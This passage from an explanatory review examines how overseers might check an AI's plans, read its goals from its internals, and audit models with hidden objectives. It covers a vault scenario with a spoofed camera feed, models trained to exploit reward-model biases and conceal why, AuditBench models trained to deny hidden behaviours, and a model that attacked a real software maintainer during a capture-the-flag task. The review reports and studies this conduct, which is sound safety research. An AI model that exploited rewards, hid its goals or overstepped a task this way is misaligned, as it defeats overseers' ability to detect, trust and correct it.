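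Bengio and colleagues also offer an answer to the reporter problem. Their system would treat "someone wrote that the diamond is safe" as an observation, and "the diamond is safe" as one of its possible causes. The statement could also be caused by a lie or a mistake, so the system can give the diamond a low probability of being safe even if everyone writes that it is. They expect a preference for short theories to help the system distinguish what is true from what people write.

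Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. A preference for short theories may avoid the theorem, because a training method with that preference favors some equally capable systems over others. But simplicity alone didn't rule out the human simulator in the vault example, and such a system could similarly learn a variable that represents what people would believe about the diamond.

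The proposal has practical limits too. The average includes only theories that the system has found, and Bengio and colleagues compare the search for them to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. They suggest starting the system with all existing scientific theories, which would prevent some omissions, but it could still miss theories that scientists have missed too. The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it checks. When they wrote, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

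Later work has advanced some of the components. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to learned world models whose simplifications have a measurable error, and to learning methods that guarantee safe improvements to an agent's policy. It presents combining them into one verifiable system as a goal for future research. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe to rely on, because errors can also enter when a system observes, remembers, evaluates or acts.

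### One plan and two checks

Suppose the vault's AI proposes to lock the inner door, switch the camera to its backup feed while the main one restarts, and open a service hatch for ventilation. The predicted video shows the diamond throughout. The table compares the two checks on different facts that might make the plan unsafe.

| Fact | Asking the predictor | Checking against a separate model |
|---|---|---|
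| The backup feed is an old recording | A direct translator reports it; a human simulator does so only if a person would notice | Detects it if the model includes the wiring |
| Restarting the camera jams the lock open, which the predictor has learned but no engineer knows | A direct translator reports it; a human simulator says the door is locked | Misses it, unless the model allows for unexplained lock failures |
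| The hatch leads to a tunnel that has never affected the video | Misses it, because the predictor has no reason to represent the tunnel | Detects it if the model includes the building plans |
| The AI will change the last step | Judges the wrong plan | Judges the wrong plan, unless it covers every possible last step |

The separate model is the better choice when engineers know the surroundings well, as in a building with complete blueprints. When the AI has learned more than the engineers, the decisive fact may be only in the predictor, but the overseer then depends on a reporter that nobody yet knows how to train reliably. The two checks miss different facts, so an overseer could reject any plan that fails either one, though this would cause more false alarms.

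This works less well if both checks use the same camera to determine the state of the vault. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested a world model that raises an alarm when an image differs from its prediction. A single false image in a genuine sequence reliably set off the alarm. When every image was false but consistent with the others, the model detected only 42% to 59% of the 498 test clips, with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate.

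## Proposals to read an agent's goal or its whole world model

An overseer can check a complete plan without knowing the agent's goal, but needs the goal to predict any steps the plan doesn't specify. The overseer can't determine the goal from behaviour alone, so some researchers want to look for it inside the agent. Others want to learn to read the agent's whole world model and use it to build a safer agent.

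### The target inside the agent

In 2023, alignment researchers proposed looking for internal target information, which is whatever an agent uses to tell which actions lead to its target. The overseer they describe knows the agent's architecture, can see its observations, actions, weights and activations, and can shut it down or retrain it. The overseer has to identify the target and judge whether it is acceptable before the agent reaches it.

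They argue that an agent must have such information if it brings about the same outcome from many different starting points, because it has to choose different actions each time and couldn't choose the right ones without some information about the outcome. The agent uses this information when it chooses, before the outcome occurs, so an overseer could in principle read it in time to intervene.

This doesn't establish what the information looks like. Suppose a tiny network keeps a room at 20 degrees. One unit measures how far the temperature is below 20 and switches on the radiator, and another measures how far it is above 20 and switches on the air conditioning. Anyone can find the number 20 among the network's parameters. If we multiply everything that enters the two units by 3 and divide everything that leaves them by 3, the thermostat behaves exactly as before, but the stored number is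 60. The overseer can still find the target by feeding in different temperatures and noting where the network switches from heating to cooling.

The same trick works on a more complicated toy agent, a mouse in a maze that contains a yellow star and a red gem. The agent runs every sequence of up to *N* moves through its transition model, scores the final state of each, and carries out the sequence with the highest score. Its value function is

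$$V = -\bigl(|m_x - s_x| + |m_y - s_y|\bigr)$$

where *m* is the position of the mouse and *s* that of the star. An overseer who has isolated this function can vary the world state fed to it. The positions below are invented.

| Change to the input | Mouse | Star | Gem | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 5) | −4 |
| Gem moved to the mouse | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | −4 |
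| Mouse moved to the gem | (2, 5) | (4, 2) | (2, 5) | −5 |
| Mouse moved to the star | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 5) | 0 |
| Mouse moved to the star's old cell, star moved away | (4, 2) | (2, 5) | (2, 5) | −5 |

The value is highest when the mouse and the star share a cell. The gem doesn't affect it, and neither does the cell (4, 2) once the star has left it, so the target is the star. But the overseer had to know three things that nobody has labelled in a trained network: which part is the value function, which inputs stand for which object, and that the agent picks high values rather than low ones.

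The value function also doesn't determine the agent's route. If two corridors reach the star within *N* moves, both end in a state with value 0, and the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. If the star is more than *N* moves away, the agent heads for the reachable cell whose coordinates are closest to the star's, even if that cell is a dead end on the wrong side of a wall.

A follow-up experiment tried a cruder method on trained maze networks. In a network trained to reach a piece of cheese, probes read the cheese's position from the middle and late layers better than they did in an untrained network or in one trained to reach the top-right corner. Probes on the cheese-trained network read the position of an irrelevant gem only about as well as probes on the untrained one. This fits the theory, since the agent needs the cheese's position to choose a move, but an agent that avoided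 cheese would need it too. The method also couldn't identify the corner as a target, because all the networks represented its position.

### Goals that are spread out and recomputed

A trained agent may have no value function to isolate. It may rely on many heuristics that each contain a small part of the target, or pursue different targets in different contexts. The 2023 proposal allows for target information to be spread over many weights and activations. It assumes only that the information is concentrated enough for the agent to use when it chooses actions, and that it will be easier to find in capable agents that search explicitly. According to the proposal, finding it in an arbitrary neural network will probably be extremely hard.

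Evidence from a language model supports some of these worries. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B as it wrote programs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next step. To read that step, they added the output to the activations of a second run of the model and asked what operation was being performed. The answer matched the next step about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time at the indentation, three tokens before the code for that step began.

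Copying the same output from a Python program into a C++ program usually made the model carry out the same step in C++. The representation therefore influences what the model does, but it specifies a step rather than the code that performs it.

The goal is also hard to trace to a fixed set of heads. When the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, the model still completed most steps, apparently because other heads took over. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. The model also seems to work out its current goal repeatedly, by comparing the task description with the code written so far. When the researchers made the 250 heads read another task's description, the model switched to that task's next step in about 94% of cases. An overseer who has read such a goal once can't assume it will last, because new text in the prompt may change it.

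These goals were written in the prompt, so an overseer could have read them there. Hidden goals are harder to read, and the evidence on them is limited. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried their method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. When the model was asked what to do about an annoying husband, its readout pointed to drastic action before it began its answer, while the original model's readout was milder. But these are single examples, and the readouts didn't always match what the model then wrote.

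An overseer who knows an agent's goal for certain may still know little about its plan. AISI itself gave Mythos 5 the goal of capturing the flag, but nobody could have inferred from that goal alone that the model would attack the maintainer of a real software project. A more abstract goal, such as helping people, would narrow the possible plans even less.

### Reading the world model and replacing the rest

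Ruthenis, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, proposes to leave the agent's goal unread. Suppose researchers could fully read and edit the world model of an artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most tasks, while its plans, heuristics and values stayed opaque. Ruthenis argues that this would be enough to make such a system safe, because the researchers could define a goal in terms of things in the world instead of sensor readings. In the vault, they could point to the diamond itself and not its image on camera. There are three ways to use such a definition:

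- Retrain the existing AI to pursue the chosen concept.
- Keep only the world model and train a new agent on it, so that goals the old agent had acquired can't interfere.
- Keep only the world model and write the search procedure by hand.

The chosen concept might be human values, the process by which people work out their values, a willingness to accept correction, or carrying out instructions the way the person meant them. If the researchers discard the old agent, they don't have to predict what it would have done. They would know the new agent's goal because they chose it, but they would still need to check its plans.

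One reason to expect a readable world model is the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that efficient concepts reflect the structure of the world, so different minds that study the same world should arrive at similar ones, such as "tree". A second reason is that many parts of an agent have to look things up in the world model, so the model should store concepts in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole model at once. Heuristics need no such format, so researchers would have to decipher them one at a time. Plans probably have a consistent format too, since the agent must be able to return to them, but Ruthenis sees less reason to expect that format to resemble anything human.

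The argument also requires the world model to be a single module, and Ruthenis admits that the evidence for this is mixed. Researchers have used a method called ROME to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in a language model's stored facts. The edited model answers questions about the tower accordingly, but it doesn't mention the tower when it talks about Rome. Qin and colleagues' finding that language models mostly store relations as separate links is also evidence against a single module.

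Ruthenis replies that researchers may not have found the unified model yet, and that current systems may not be capable enough to need one. An AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them would benefit from a unified model, since a heated argument may affect how the opponent plays. This is a plausible reason for more capable systems to connect their knowledge. But if unified models appear only in future systems, tests on current systems can do little to confirm the premise.

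Readers of the proposal objected that two agents with the same world model can want very different things. Ruthenis agrees that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make an agent want paperclips, and answers that the researchers would supply the goal. Another reader pointed out that a world model may contain several concepts that roughly match "human values", and that training affects which ones the agent learns. Ruthenis concedes that human values may be too muddled to find, but expects concepts such as accepting correction to be more definite, unless the natural abstraction hypothesis is false.

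Ruthenis divides a world model into a store of concepts and an engine that simulates what would happen under different conditions, and concedes that the arguments for readability apply mainly to the store. The engine may interact with the agent's heuristics in opaque ways, so researchers might see which concepts were active in a simulation without being able to follow it. This is the most important concession for predicting plans, because an agent that compares plans needs something like this engine to work out their consequences.

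### Looking for the operator's values

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen and colleagues, 2022) proposes using an AI's world model to infer a human operator's goal, rather than the AI's own. One part of the AI would learn to predict observations, and another would search for actions. Once the predictor had a good model of the operator, a further program would infer the operator's values from it, and the search would look for actions that promote those values. The program could draw on everything the predictor had learned about people, including how the operator would act in situations that never occurred.

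The inference favours goals that are simple and that the operator is good at achieving:

$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{p_U}$$

*U* is a possible goal, and *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. *p<sub>U</sub>* is the share of random policies that would achieve *U* at least as well as the operator does. Suppose the operator makes a cup of tea (the figures are invented). "Wants tea" takes 10 bits to describe, and one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well, so its weight is 1. "Wants to make exactly these hand movements" takes 40 bits, and one policy in 2<sup>30</sup> would do at least as well, so its weight is about 0.001. "Wants to avoid tea" takes 11 bits, but nearly every random policy avoids tea at least as well as the operator does, so its weight is about 0.0005.

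The formula therefore rejects the reversed goals that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, but only because it assumes that the operator is competent. Gillen and colleagues expect the method to treat human irrationality as a lack of skill rather than as a strange goal. They admit that the method might instead find a simple goal that the operator would reject, and consider this an empirical question.

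The program could also pick the wrong agent, such as a chess computer, which has a simpler goal than a person and may pursue it more competently. Gillen and colleagues would need a reliable way to recognise the operator. They mention a related proposal that considers only agents who helped cause the AI to exist. More fundamentally, the formula needs a list of the computations represented in the world model, and they don't know how to get one from a neural network, even in principle.

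By the end of the project, one researcher considered this a key difficulty, along with the risk that learned parts of the system would develop goals of their own. Another had come to doubt that the first AI to reach general intelligence would have this modular design. That doubt matters because the proposal relies heavily on the design. An overseer would know where to find the goal because engineers had put it in a known place, as with MuZero's plans.

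### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test ways of finding a model's goal by giving a model a secret one and asking others to discover it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The secret goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained the model on made-up documents describing all 52 errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it not to reveal why it did so.

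The model also exploited errors it had never practised exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 habits. But to predict that the model would put chocolate in an omelette, an overseer would need to know both this goal and the model's belief that reward models score chocolate highly.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the odd behaviours and asked for its root cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed.

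The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, to see which features were active. These features led the team to the documents about reward models. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence worked equally well, so this success doesn't show that the tool read a goal from the model.

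Better evidence comes from a test in which the model writes the omelette recipe. A search for text similar to the recipe finds only more recipes, but features related to reward-model errors are active while the model writes it, and switching them on and off affects whether it adds chocolate. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from a single game with four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains a model's faults.

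### Audits in 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an AI agent as the investigator. They gave the agent a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, and which they had trained on generic data that didn't include the documents about reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time when it had this tool but no training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

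This is evidence that a hidden goal can be read without the data that created it, but the method still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The results also depended on which layer the researchers read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one just before the middle of the network. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions still named individual biases but no longer mentioned reward models. Longer training may not help, since *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that it can worsen performance on some auditing tasks.

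Other methods find traces of planted goals more easily. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning. In a model with the same 52 biases, words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) stood out. These words point to individual behaviours, and an investigator would still have to work out the common motive. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six runs the top-ranked feature named the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert. But the ranking compared transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that did not, so somebody must already have noticed the behaviour.

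In a larger comparison, tools that don't read activations did better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator was right 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time when a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format.

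Tools that read or edited activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly not to confess. On these models, the investigator's average success rate was 46.9% with the tools, compared with 40.2% with conversation alone. When models were trained more strongly not to confess, the tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. Part of the problem was that the investigator had trouble interpreting the tools' output. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool correctly found features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

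These experiments test for behaviours more than goals, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. The results still make it doubtful that access to activations is the main thing investigators lack.

### Whether a reading would persuade anyone

Even a correct reading of a dangerous goal might not lead anyone to act on it. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical case in which a well-tested method reports that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Redwood doubts that the people in charge would take a costly step, such as withdrawing the model, if nobody could understand how the action would cause those consequences, even after an explanation.

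Redwood therefore argues that evidence of misalignment must rest at least partly on behaviour that people can understand. Internal evidence could be enough if the malign reasoning it reveals also predicts what the AI does. The omelette test works in this way, because changing the features changed the recipe. Internal evidence can also help investigators find an input that makes the AI misbehave, though with enough searching they might make any model look bad. If an AI has sabotaged some research, its internal state could provide modest evidence that it did so deliberately.

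Redwood Research offers no data for this forecast of how people will react. It seems plausible for decisions that many people must agree to, but it conflicts with the purpose of reading a target early, which is to act before the agent has done anything wrong. Redwood allows that, even without general agreement, staff who trust the reading could tighten their safeguards, or researchers could use the detector to test ways of removing the misalignment. The second use needs a robust detector, because training can teach an AI to evade a weak one.

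A company could also commit in advance to act on a particular reading, perhaps through a binding contract, so that nobody has to be persuaded at the time. Such a commitment would need a detector with few false alarms. In AuditBench, when researchers edited activations to make models more honest, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have.
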